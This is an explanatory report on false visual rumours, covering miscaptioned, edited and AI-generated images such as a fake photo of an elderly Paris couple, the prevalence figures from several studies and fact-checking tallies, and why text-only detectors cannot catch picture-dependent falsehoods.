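# Manipulated images and deepfakes in false rumours, and why text-only detectors miss them

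## What is a visual rumour, and what forms does it take?

A rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has confirmed it. Some rumours turn out to be true and some stay unresolved; a false rumour is one that later evidence shows to be untrue. Many rumours spread with a picture or video, and people believe some of them mainly because they think they have seen the event happen. A visual rumour is one that would no longer make sense, or would lose its apparent proof, without its picture or video. Fact-checkers at news agencies and charities investigate such claims by hand. Computer scientists have also built automatic detectors for false rumours, but many of these process only the words of a post.

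The idea of taking the picture away comes from *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey in which human raters sorted the claims in nearly 136,000 English-language fact-checks. The raters counted a claim as "media-based" if, without its picture, video or audio, it would become incoherent, become much less effective, lose the evidence for its truth, or disappear altogether. A picture of a burning building with the words "look what they did" would count, but a post about mortgage rates above a stock photograph of a house would not, because the claim reads the same without the photograph. Many cases fall in between, and Dufour and colleagues describe the judgement as partly subjective. Their raters went through several rounds of trial labelling before they agreed on how to make it.

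### Miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated pictures

Visual rumours differ in whether and how the picture was altered, and often it was not. A miscaptioned picture is a genuine picture presented with a false date, place, identity or event. Researchers also call such pictures "out of context", and they have historically been the most common form among fact-checked images.

The riots in France in October 2026 produced several visual rumours. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, traced a video captioned "Mass Looting Amid Protests in France!" to a Nike store in Los Angeles that thieves had ransacked in November 2023. Another clip, said to show looted French goods on sale in the street, showed street vendors in Madrid and had appeared online five days before the riots began.

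The same footage can be reused repeatedly. Euronews (2026) reported in April on a Paris video from 2022 that was circulating as if it were new, and in July Atkinson (2026), in *Paris protest video falsely labelled as World Cup riot*, found a clip of unrest in Paris in 2022 with a caption about Morocco fans rioting after a World Cup defeat. A false caption can also be partly correct. Lee (2026), in *False claim about French church fire fans anti-migrant flames*, examined a genuine video of smoke beside a basilica in Bordeaux. The caption named the right church but said immigrants were setting fire to it, when the smoke came from a homeless person's burning tent.

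An edited picture is a genuine picture that someone altered after it was taken. The practice is much older than computers. Dufour and colleagues reproduce a 1937 photograph of Stalin beside a later official version, in which a retoucher had airbrushed out his associate Nikolai Yezhov after Yezhov fell from favour. An edit can also leave every object in place. A 1994 cover of *Time* magazine darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph, which made him look more sinister, while *Newsweek* ran the same photograph on its cover.

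A generative model makes all or most of an AI-generated picture. *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the October images from France included a girl with a misspelled placard who had never marched and a Pink Panther in front of a riot-police lorry. Widely followed accounts mixed these with real photographs of the protests and with real photographs retouched with AI. Elected politicians and a police union shared them without checking.

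A genuine photograph altered with an AI tool, like the retouched photographs, is still an edited picture rather than an AI-generated one, because it began as a record of a real scene. Tools that look for signs of AI do not always make this distinction. When Lee and Summers ran a video of flags on the Eiffel Tower through Meta's identification tool, the positive result meant that someone had either created or edited the video with generative AI.

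Manipulated pictures here means edited and AI-generated pictures, but not miscaptioned ones. Dufour and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling a false caption on an untouched image "context manipulation". The word "deepfake" dates from a Reddit post of late 2017, where it meant a face swap made with a neural network. It now covers any AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio that shows a person or event falsely, so it overlaps with both forms of manipulation. A standard example is a video about a coup in France that never took place, which alarmed foreign officials. The OECD's entry on it in a database of AI incidents is titled *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025).

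Fake screenshots and forged documents are better understood as a kind of subject matter than as a fourth form of visual rumour. Dufour and colleagues label an image's content separately from how it was manipulated. They class images that look like a photograph of one scene as "basic", and those with charts, added text or the buttons and frames of a screenshot as "complex". A screenshot can therefore take any of the forms above. A genuine screenshot of an old post that someone passes off as today's is miscaptioned. A real post with its wording changed is edited, as is a mock-up that copies a real website's layout and fills in invented words. A model may also have generated the whole image. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Magazine Cover Broadcast on CNews Causes Misinformation* (2026) describes one such forgery, an AI-generated magazine cover featuring two politicians, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Najat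 Vallaud-Belkacem, which a presenter on the French channel CNews showed to viewers. The channel corrected the error on air, and Braun-Pivet reported it to the broadcasting regulator.

### The elderly couple in Paris

One picture from the October riots is worth following in detail, because the story began without it and outlived its exposure.

On 17 October 2026, French protests over education spending and the cost of living turned into riots. Leduc (2026), in *Rumeur ou drame avéré*, reports nearly 1,800 arrests nationwide and about 1,500 shops looted or damaged. That evening Dominique Rizet, a police and justice commentator for the news channel BFMTV, told viewers about messages he was getting from police officers. He said he had just read that someone had attacked a couple aged about 80 at the Place de la République in Paris, robbed them and left them almost naked. *No, esta imagen de una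 pareja de ancianos semidesnudos tras ser "asaltados"* (2026), a Spanish fact-check by Maldita.es, times the remark at about 20:54. Rizet did not claim to have witnessed the attack, and BFMTV's live pictures did not show the couple. Police unions and public figures repeated the story, and according to Leduc it became the most discussed subject on X within two hours.

The rumour had so far been only in words, and the picture came from elsewhere. Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* uses investigations by France 24 and the BBC to trace its origin. An Israeli account posted the picture on X on 17 October, flagged as AI content, with a description that placed the couple near the presidential palace rather than at the Place de la République. Other users then shared it without the label. The director of Infos-Israel.News, the outlet behind the account,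 later told the BBC that her team had made the picture with ChatGPT, without a reference image.

By the next day the rumour was circulating as a photograph. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) preserves a post in which the X account WarMonitor3 said that rioters in Paris had robbed an 80-year-old couple the night before and made them take off all their clothes. The post said a widely circulating photo showed the couple "being assisted by police after the incident", although they are wearing underwear in the picture. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) cites a TF1 Info report that one post with a version of the image had passed three million views by 19 October.

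Fact-checkers' most direct evidence that the picture was AI-made was a labelled original and an admission from its maker. They also found an invisible watermark. Google DeepMind developed this watermark, SynthID, which AI tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao place in their output and a matching detector can read. Lead Stories uploaded the WarMonitor3 image to the SynthID detector and to OpenAI's verification tool, and both returned a positive result.

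The visible flaws in the image were the weakest evidence. Summers lists two merged heads in the background, a figure without legs, and the woman's distorted left hand. France 24 added that the bollard in the foreground was not a type usually found in Paris. Such flaws help a careful reader, but they would not have settled the matter alone.

Maldita.es found two very similar versions in circulation, the larger with OpenAI's mark and the smaller with Google's. The smaller picture is not a photograph, but it could be either a reworked copy of the larger one or a separate creation, because the Google result means "created or edited".

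It is unclear whether anyone attacked an elderly couple that night. When CheckNews, the fact-checking desk of the newspaper *Libération*, questioned Rizet the next day, he said that a police source had sent him the information at 20:47, while he was on air. According to Maldita.es, he did not answer when CheckNews asked him to confirm the story. Leduc reported on 19 October that neither the Paris police nor the prosecutor's office had recorded a complaint, and that the emergency services had no record of helping such a couple at the Place de la République. The prosecutor's office told TF1 Info the same day that it had no information supporting the allegation, and urged caution. Summers, writing on 26 October, reported no confirmation either.

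All this counts against the story, because so public an attack on two 80-year-olds would normally leave some trace. It does not disprove the story, since victims do not always go to the police. The claim that the picture shows the victims is false, but the attack itself remains an unconfirmed rumour. In the verdict of *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026), Full Fact addresses the two claims in separate sentences, calling the image AI-made and stating that it found no official confirmation of the attack.

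### Three separate questions

The case is confusing mainly because people use the word "fake" to answer three different questions. Is the picture authentic, meaning that a camera recorded the scene and nobody has altered its content since? Does the caption describe the picture accurately? Did the event happen, regardless of what the picture shows?

For the WarMonitor3 post, the answers are no, no and unconfirmed. For the video of the Los Angeles looters, they are yes, no and yes, because the footage is genuine, it does not show France, and rioters did loot shops in France that month. Readers would be wrong to conclude from the label "fake" that there was no looting, or to trust the video because they know the looting happened.

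People also mistake real images for fakes. CEDMO, a Central European fact-checking network, describes social media users who accused the Canadian broadcaster CBC of publishing an AI-generated image of two crying women. The image was a real photograph distributed by Reuters, and the accusation appears to have started with a mistaken answer from Grok, the chatbot on X.

The invented posts below all concern a flood in an imaginary town, Aldmere.

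| Invented post | Is the picture authentic? | Is the caption true of it? | Did the flood happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the flooded high street: "Aldmere last night" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of sandbags put out as a precaution: "Sandbags in Aldmere today". The post then reports a flood | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of another town's flood in 2019: "Aldmere last night" | Yes | No | Yes |
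| The same photograph and caption, but Aldmere stayed dry | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph of the real flood with a stormier sky edited in: "Aldmere high street under water" | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated picture: "AI illustration of the rumoured Aldmere flood" | No | Yes | No |
| AI-generated picture: "Photo from Aldmere last night" | No | No | Yes |
| The same picture and caption, but Aldmere stayed dry | No | No | No |

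All eight combinations can occur. The sandbags row pairs a genuine picture with a true caption, so its false claim has to appear elsewhere in the post. If the true caption reported the flood, there would have been a flood.

The French couple's case closely resembles the two rows where the picture is AI-generated but the answers about the caption are opposite. While the picture kept its AI label, nobody presented it as a photograph. Once people shared it without the label, it became false evidence.

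### The systems that try to answer them

Automatic systems differ in which of these questions they can address. A text-only detector, often a language model, judges a post from its words alone. Given the WarMonitor3 post, it would process the two sentences about a robbery but not the image.

A synthetic-image detector is a classifier trained to distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, usually by measurable pixel patterns called forensic traces. It assesses only part of an image's authenticity, because it isn't designed to catch a real photograph with a false caption. The SynthID check instead looks for a watermark that the generating tool deliberately adds.

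A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, so it can compare a picture with its caption and comment on either. A retrieval-based fact-checker searches the web or an archive for earlier copies of the picture and for reports of the event, then bases its verdict on the results. This automates some of what Lee and Summers did by hand with the Madrid video.

The leading general-purpose models of 2026 accept images as well as text, so "text-only" describes how developers built a particular system, not a limit on what AI can do. The same model can be text-only in one product, where developers pass it only the words of a post, and a vision-language model in another.

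## How many false rumours depend on pictures, and how many of those pictures are fake?

There is no complete list of false rumours, so researchers can't directly count how many depend on pictures. Instead, they usually count the claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate or the posts that social network users marked as misleading. Such counts are still fairly rare. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) observed that earlier research had mostly discussed how AI-made falsehoods might affect society and had paid less attention to how common they are.

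The available counts seem to contradict one another. For AI-made content alone, the published shares include 12%, 16% and 32%. They differ partly because they are percentages of different totals. A monthly tally of all fact-checks includes claims with no picture, such as an invented quotation, while a collection of misleading images contains only images. The same AI-generated pictures therefore make up a smaller share of the tally than of the collection.

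### The share that depends on a picture

The main evidence here is still AMMEBA, the survey that supplied the test of removing the picture. Dufour and colleagues drew their fact-checks from 166 websites that use ClaimReview, a standard markup for labelling web pages as fact-checks. Two American sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, account for about 22% of them. Most date from after 2016, when the markup was introduced, and collection stopped in November 2023. The team kept only the 135,838 fact-checks that covered a single claim and found it false or misleading.

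Eighty-three raters in India and the United States labelled them. They were told to treat each fact-check as true and make no editorial judgements. This kept the raters' politics out of the data, but it also meant they missed anything the fact-checkers had missed.

About 80% of the claims depended on a picture, a video or a sound recording. Dufour and colleagues calculated this share over a moving 120-day window and found it roughly level from 2019 onwards. Still images were the usual medium at first, but video became more common from 2022. By the end of the study, video featured in more than 60% of the claims that relied on media, which works out at about half of all the false claims that fact-checkers were handling.

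The 80% of false claims that depend on an image include some whose image only states the claim in words. Dufour and colleagues label this kind a "text-based image", and text-recognition software found at least some writing on about 80% of all the images they studied. One text-based image in their paper announces that cannabis oil and vitamin B17 destroy cancer cells and that the US regulator has banned both. Removing the image would remove the claim, so it counts as image-dependent, even though the image doesn't appear to show anything happening. The share of false claims that rest on apparent visual evidence must therefore be lower than 80%.

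### Miscaptioned pictures outnumber manipulated ones

Dufour and colleagues then had raters look more closely at still images, but only where the raters could still open the original post or an archived copy. That left 32,320 pairs of a claim and an image in the main stage. At every date with enough data, the most common type was an image presented with a false statement about what it showed or where it came from, followed by text-based images. Images with altered or synthesised content were the least common.

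Dufour and colleagues point out that this order matches the effort involved. A false caption requires no work on the image, and putting words on an image requires only a little. Editing a scene convincingly used to take skill, but generative tools have made it much easier. The order may therefore have changed after their data ended, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge.

More than half of the miscaptioned images had the false caption added as text on the image itself. They still count as miscaptioned, because a viewer can see that someone added the words afterwards. The format is convenient for spreading a rumour, since anyone who shares the image passes on the false caption without retyping it.

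Newer data from the social network X support the same conclusion and include percentages. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built the CONVEX dataset from X's Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's. X shows a note under a post once enough raters from different political camps agree that it is helpful.

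The team started with all of the about 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 whose writers had marked a post as misleading. They kept the notes that contained words such as "photo", "graphic", "clip" or "footage", then fetched the posts that were still available. This gave them 66,135 pairs of a note and a post for images, and 86,131 for videos.

There were too many pairs to label by hand, so a list of keywords assigned each pair a category based on the wording of the note. For example, "photoshopped" indicated an edited picture and "reused photo" a miscaptioned one. Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, also labelled each pair using the post, its picture or video, and the note. If the two labels differed, the model labelled the pair again, this time given the keyword label, and the majority of the three labels became the final label.

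Among the images, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Among the videos, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 9.3% edited and 12.8% AI-generated. The difference may arise because videos are harder to edit than still images. Across all the pairs, about 69% used a genuine picture or video with a false caption and about 30% used a manipulated one.

Chrysidis and colleagues checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic label for 91% to 95% of images, depending on the category, and 87% to 91% of videos. Agreement was 92% for miscaptioned images. Even if the other 8% were all manipulated, and no miscaptioned images had been given a different label, miscaptioned images would still make up about 55% of the total.

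A more serious limit is that the dataset records what note-writers alleged. Only about 28% to 36% of the posts, depending on the category, had even one note that raters agreed was helpful or agreed was unhelpful. Notes on the other posts were still waiting for a verdict. CONVEX is best treated as a collection of posts that at least one volunteer called misleading, and some of those volunteers were surely wrong. The hand check compared the types of picture, so it doesn't show whether the posts were false.

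The shares also depend on whether notes or posts are counted, because one post can attract several notes. AI-generated videos drew 1.61 notes each on average and miscaptioned ones 1.85, so counting notes gives miscaptioned videos slightly more weight. If those averages hold for the pairs in the dataset, counting each post once would raise the AI-generated share of videos from about 13% to about 15%, and of images from 16% to 17%. The order of the categories would stay the same for both videos and images.

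### AI-generated content is a growing minority

Pooled figures don't show change over time, and the prevalence of AI-generated content has changed most. In AMMEBA, AI-generated images made up a tiny share of the altered and synthetic images until early 2023. They then quickly became more common, at about the time a synthetic picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral. By the end of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary edits.

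Some of that rise came from fact-checkers giving more attention to AI-generated images. Dufour and colleagues calculated the average number of fact-checks each image received, which they called the "Hype Index". For AI-generated images it rose sharply in early 2023, then fell back to about the level of other manipulated images. They removed duplicates before calculating each type's share, so the picture of the Pope's jacket counted only once, however many newsrooms wrote about it. This doesn't correct for which images fact-checkers chose to check, and in 2023 AI-generated pictures were a novelty that readers wanted explained.

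In CONVEX, the monthly number of notes on AI-generated pictures and videos rose steadily, with the fastest recent growth in video. The number on edited pictures stayed roughly flat, and miscaptioned pictures remained the largest group throughout. Chrysidis and colleagues found that surges in AI-generated content often coincided with the release of new tools, such as free access to GPT-4o's image generator in April 2025 and, for video, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The timing doesn't prove that the releases caused the surges, but wider access to the tools is the obvious explanation.

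The British charity Full Fact has noticed the same growth. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reported that four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 involved suspected AI content, compared with at least 27 in October 2025. The charity made this comparison "without attempting to quantify this in any rigorous way". Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

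The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, has a longer and more regular record. It sends its member fact-checkers a questionnaire every month and combines the answers, according to an interview it gave to the EESC, an EU advisory body. It had 55 such members at the time. In the months below, between 32 and 38 organisations replied. The figures show the share of all published fact-checks that dealt with content created or altered with AI.

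AI-generated disinformation reached a record in October 2025, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). It accounted for 12% of fact-checks that month, or 210 of 1,722, according to *OSINT Pulse* (2025), a newsletter from the Indian news site NewsMeter. The share rose to 16% in December (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026) and 20% in January 2026 (EDMO, *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe*, 2026).

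| Month | All fact-checks | Involving AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share of AI content peaked equally in January and March 2026. EDMO's reported month-to-month changes imply about 17% in February and 11% in May. The September figure comes from EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), published on 20 October, before the French riots and the picture of the elderly couple. The share was only three percentage points higher in September 2026 than eleven months earlier, and it had been higher in between.

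News events probably explain much of the monthly change in fact-checks involving AI. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) attributed 665 of March's fact-checks, 39% of the total, to the war. In April the war accounted for 174, and fact-checks involving AI fell by 30%, though the total barely changed. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the fall in AI fact-checks: the lack of a new crisis or big event, and OpenAI's decision to discontinue its Sora video app. According to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), the June increase was probably due to a craze for AI-generated clips of football fans, many of them sexualised.

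This differs from what Dufour and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. They compared their trends with a set of notable events and saw little sign that the events changed the mix of media in false claims. The most likely reason for the difference is speed, because people can now generate a convincing clip of a news event within hours. They can also earn money from the views, which EDMO repeatedly gives as a motive. Neither study tested this explanation.

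Dufour and colleagues also wrote that people keep expecting some event to be the first dominated by AI-generated misinformation, and that this had not yet happened. The Iran war is a fair test of that expectation, because EDMO described it as one of the largest disinformation phenomena ever detected in the EU and reported extensive use of AI. The 338 AI-related fact-checks in March equal about half of the 665 on the war, but some concerned other subjects, such as the Hungarian election, so AI content made up at most about half of the war's fact-checks and probably less. Other fact-checks on the war dealt with old photographs passed off as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

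EDMO's lists of the most widespread false stories show that AI-generated pictures and pictures taken out of context often appear together. Three of the four leading stories in January were about "videos and images (AI or out of context)". Their subjects were celebrations in Venezuela, protests against US immigration agents and protests in Iran. EDMO did not say how many of the pictures were of each kind. One of the leading stories in March depended on genuine video instead. Rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and people dismissed genuine videos of him as AI-generated.

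EDMO's shares are also lower than they would be in a set of pictures alone. If about 80% of fact-checks concern claims that depend on media, as in AMMEBA, then 15% of all fact-checks is about 19% of the media-dependent ones, and the peak of 20% becomes 25%. These conversions are rough because the 80% is an English-language figure from 2023, but they put EDMO's September figure fairly close to the 16% of images and 13% of videos in CONVEX.

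ImageWhisperer, the website of the verification trainer Henk van Ess, gives a higher estimate. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 3,876 fact-checked claims from 1 January to 22 July 2026 and classes 1,229 of them, or 32%, as involving AI. The claims come from a Google database of fact-checks from around the world. Google's Gemini model sorted each claim by type, method and several other features, according to the methods note in ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026).

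The 32% therefore measures what one model classified as AI-involved. It could be too high if the model inferred AI involvement from a mention of AI in a fact-check, or about right if organisations outside Europe see more AI-made content. The European figure for the same months stayed between about 11% and 20%, and neither tally shows which explanation is correct.

### AI-generated pictures get more than their share of attention

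A count of posts gives a picture that nobody saw the same weight as one that reached millions. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore looked separately at the most popular posts in CONVEX. For each post they added up the reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% of that month's image posts or, for videos, that month's video posts. They then defined a ratio, the "virality share":

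V = (the category's share of viral posts) ÷ (the category's share of all posts)

They calculated both shares within the same month. If AI-generated images made up 10% of the image posts in a month and 20% of the viral ones, V would be 2. A value of 1 means that a category goes viral in proportion to its share of image posts, and a value below 1 means that it goes viral less often than that.

Averaged over the months, V was 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos. Edited images (1.02) and videos (1.13) were close to proportional, while miscaptioned images (0.91) and videos (0.97) were slightly below.

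AI-generated images therefore appeared among the most popular posts about one and a half times as often as their overall share would predict. Multiplying the overall shares by the average ratios suggests that about 25% of viral misleading images were AI-generated (16.3% × 1.56) and about 55% were genuine pictures with false captions (60.2% × 0.91). For videos, the same calculation suggests that nearly three-quarters were genuine footage with false captions. These figures are approximate, because an average of monthly ratios need not match the ratio for the whole period.

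The monthly values are based on very few posts. X opened Community Notes to images in general in May 2023, and the image pairs since then number at most about 2,000 a month, so the top 1% is at most about twenty posts. If 16% of images are AI-generated, a proportional share of the twenty would be about three, and one more would raise V by about 0.3. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the monthly figures fluctuate, and they put more weight on AI-generated content being over-represented in most months.

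The selection of posts that receive notes may also be biased. AI-generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones, so volunteers seem slower to notice them. If less popular AI-generated posts often get no note, the ones that do will be more popular than AI-generated posts in general, which would inflate V. The dataset contains only posts with notes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

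Chrysidis and colleagues also compared reposts and replies with likes, after putting all three on a common scale. AI-generated posts got relatively more likes, and miscaptioned posts got relatively more reposts and replies. A repost shows a rumour to new readers, so a miscaptioned picture may spread further than its total engagement suggests. These measures don't show whether anyone believed the posts.

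### Who chose the sample

Every figure so far depends on which claims someone chose to check. Dufour and colleagues argue that fact-checks are a reasonable sample because experienced fact-checkers pick claims at least partly in proportion to their impact or harm. That is plausible for rumours that spread in public, but less so for rumours that stay in private chats, which fact-checkers may never see.

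Fact-checkers' choices can distort the counts in either direction. A picture can be easier to check than a vague verbal rumour, because a reverse image search may find the original within minutes. That would raise the share of visual claims. Dufour and colleagues suspect that some of their trends reflect fact-checkers' habits, and they attribute the growth of video partly to fact-checkers adapting to it. However, their raters also saw images that looked AI-generated although the fact-check never mentioned it. As instructed, they recorded no AI in these cases, so AMMEBA undercounts AI-generated images to some extent.

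AMMEBA also covers only English, and its authors do not generalise to other languages. Raters could examine an image in detail only if the original post or an archived copy survived, and the authors expect platforms to remove more harmful posts sooner. CONVEX is also missing deleted posts, which the team could not retrieve.

CONVEX also cannot show how many false rumours depend on pictures, because the team selected only notes that mention a picture. Dividing its 152,000 pairs by the 1.8 million notes would greatly underestimate the share of misleading posts that are visual, at about 8%, because a note can correct a picture without using any of the keywords, and notes on posts that had disappeared are counted in the 1.8 million but not in the 152,000.

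Note-writers also introduce some errors. About 9% of notes on AI-generated images named a particular AI system, and Grok was the system named most often in notes on images. Many of these mentions were links to a chatbot's answer, offered as evidence, but chatbots are sometimes wrong about pictures. EDMO reported that in March 2026 Grok wrongly attributed genuine footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, to Pakistan or Afghanistan. Because only about 9% of the notes name an AI system, such errors have a small effect on the overall shares, but they fall in the category that people most want to measure.

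Researchers can sample a platform directly instead of relying on what fact-checkers choose to check. In a study that Dufour and colleagues review, Yang, Davis and Hindman took a random sample of political images from Facebook and labelled them by hand. A large part of the sample contained misinformation, in four main forms: doctored images, memes with misleading text, images attached to misleading posts, and images of text alone. Only the doctored images are necessarily manipulated in the sense used here. Because the sample was drawn from all political images, it can be used to estimate how many of those images mislead, but not how many false rumours need an image.

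WhatsApp is harder to study because most of its chats are private. Dufour and colleagues also review a dataset by Reis and colleagues, who searched public WhatsApp groups for fact-checked images in the run-up to Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. The dataset records which of these images people shared in the groups, but not whether each image was miscaptioned or manipulated. It also starts from fact-checks, so it has the same selection problem as the larger counts. On COVID-19 rumours, Dufour and colleagues note that Brennen and colleagues also found that false context was common among visual claims and altered content much less so.

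### Are fakes the main vehicle?

The table brings the main counts together. The second column matters most when comparing them.

| Source | What the percentages are shares of | Who assigned the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and colleagues | 135,838 English fact-checks of false claims, up to late 2023 | Trained raters, following the fact-check | About 80% depend on media; false context commonest among images |
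| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | 66,135 note–post pairs on X, 2021 to January 2026 | Keywords and a vision-language model | 60.2% miscaptioned, 23.3% edited, 16.3% AI-generated |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, videos | 86,131 note–post pairs on X, same period | Keywords and a vision-language model | 75.6% miscaptioned, 9.3% edited, 12.8% AI-generated |
| EDMO | All fact-checks by 32 to 38 European organisations in a month | The fact-checkers | AI in 12% (October 2025), 20% (January and March 2026), 15% (September 2026) |
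| Full Fact | Everything the charity fact-checks | The charity | AI-generated content in nearly a quarter (October 2026) |
| ImageWhisperer | 3,876 fact-checks worldwide, January to July 2026 | Gemini | AI in 32% |

None of these counts supports the claim that most false rumours spread through manipulated pictures, though people often describe fakes as the main way they spread. If 80% of fact-checked false claims depend on media, and 30% of those involve a manipulated picture or video, then about 24% of all the claims involve one. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples, but it would have to double to get near half.

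"Main" could also mean the largest single type, which depends on how a tally divides claims into types. In ImageWhisperer's tally for the first seven months of 2026, the top claim type was "fabricated text claim", ahead of any kind of picture. The top method of deception was "full AI generation", even though 68% of the claims involved no AI, because the non-AI claims were spread over many smaller methods. Merging a few of those methods could easily create a category larger than full AI generation.

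A model assigned these types, so a small difference in how often two of them appear would mean little. A claim that the model labelled as fabricated text could still have appeared with a picture.

Most of the English-language false claims that fact-checkers examined depended on a picture, a video or a recording. Where researchers have sorted the pictures and videos by type, most were genuine but had a false caption. A substantial minority of visual rumours depend on manipulated pictures, and of these, the AI-generated ones are growing fastest. AI-generated pictures also attract more attention on X than their numbers would predict.

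The ratio of miscaptioned to manipulated pictures is the figure most likely to change, because CONVEX ends in January 2026 and image and video generators have improved since then. Based on the pooled shares, if the number of miscaptioned pictures stayed the same, manipulated ones would have to become about 2.3 times as numerous to match them.

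## Why can a text-only language model not catch a rumour carried by a picture?

Most visual rumours pair a genuine picture with a false caption, often an ordinary one that would be true beside a different picture. In the imaginary town of Aldmere, "Aldmere last night" is a true caption for a photograph of the flooded high street but a false one for a photograph of another town's flood. A text-only detector receives the same three words for both posts, so it has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

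Some language models include a little randomness and may give different answers to the same question. This doesn't help, because the variation has nothing to do with the pictures. A larger model doesn't help either, because the information that separates the two posts is missing from the input.

### The best possible score from words alone

Even a perfect text-only detector would have a limit, and it is easy to calculate. Suppose the detector had complete records showing, for every text, what share of the posts with that text are false. Its best strategy would be to give each text its more common label. Its accuracy would then be the average, over all texts, of the larger of the two shares:

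A(text) = Σₜ P(t) × max[P(true | t), P(false | t)]

Here P(t) is the share of all posts that have the text t, and P(false | t) is the share of the posts with that text that are false.

Suppose 100 posts all use the caption "Aldmere last night". The flood happened, and 40 of the posts show it, but the other 60 show floods elsewhere. Because most of the posts are false, the most accurate text-only rule is to label every post false. That rule is right 60 times but mislabels all 40 true posts. Labelling every post true would be right only 40 times, and picking "false" at random 60% of the time would be right about 52 times.

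Accuracy can make a text-only detector look better than it is. If 95 of 100 pictures posted with the same words were false, labelling every post false would score 95% but wrongly flag every true post. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate, the share of false posts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of true posts that it wrongly flags. For posts with identical words, a text-only detector's two rates are always equal, apart from chance. Flagging everything makes both 100%, and flagging 60% at random makes both about 60%.

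Real posts have many different texts, and the formula averages over them. Suppose a second group of 100 posts all repeat a sentence that is false whatever the picture shows. The best text-only rule gets all of these right, which raises its score over the 200 posts to 80%, but it is no better than before at telling true flood posts from false ones.

Adding the picture can't lower the best possible score, because a detector can always ignore the picture and apply the text-only rule. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for medical prediction, where the extra input might be a laboratory measurement. They also showed that the best score rises exactly when the new input changes the best answer for some cases.

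The flood posts show why that condition matters. Suppose ten of the 60 false pictures contain palm trees, which do not grow in Aldmere. A detector that also processes pictures could be certain that those ten posts are false, but the text-only rule had already labelled them false. Of the other 90 posts, 50 are false, so "false" is still the best answer for them and the score stays at 60%. If 30 of the false pictures contain palm trees instead, 40 of the remaining 70 posts are true, so the best answer for them becomes "true". The score rises to 70%, and the detector no longer labels any true posts false.

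A particular system may still fall short of a higher limit. Chowdhury and colleagues call this shortfall the "learner gap", and one test set shows how large it can be. For *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) took captions and photographs from four news organisations and used software to find a second, wrong photograph that seemed to fit each caption. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, one match was a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile.

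Every caption in NewsCLIPpings appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a text-only model can score no better than 50%, the same as guessing. One model Luo and colleagues trained took both the caption and the photograph. On a mixture of all their matching methods, it correctly identified 70% of the true pairs and 50% of the false ones, or about 60% overall. The photographs made a much better score possible, but a model of that time could use only a little of the information in them.

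### A condition on the argument

A text-only detector can sometimes catch a rumour whose falsehood lies in a mismatch between words and picture. If a caption has only ever circulated with one false picture, P(false | t) is 100%, and a detector with a record of that caption can label it correctly without the picture. This helps with old rumours, because people copy them word for word, but not with captions that are new or as generic as "Aldmere last night". Reviews of the field sometimes state the limit too broadly. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of vision-language models for detecting fake news, describes any detector confined to words or to pictures as inherently insufficient for such mismatches. That is true only if the same words also appear with pictures that match them. Some test sets have a related weakness that lets text-only models score well on them.

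Connecting the language model to a search engine doesn't remove the limit either. A search could confirm that Aldmere flooded, but not that the picture shows the flood. It could even make the result worse, because a system that treated the confirmed flood as support for the posts would label all 100 true and get 60 wrong. The "Mass Looting" video from Los Angeles poses the same problem, because rioters really had looted shops in France.

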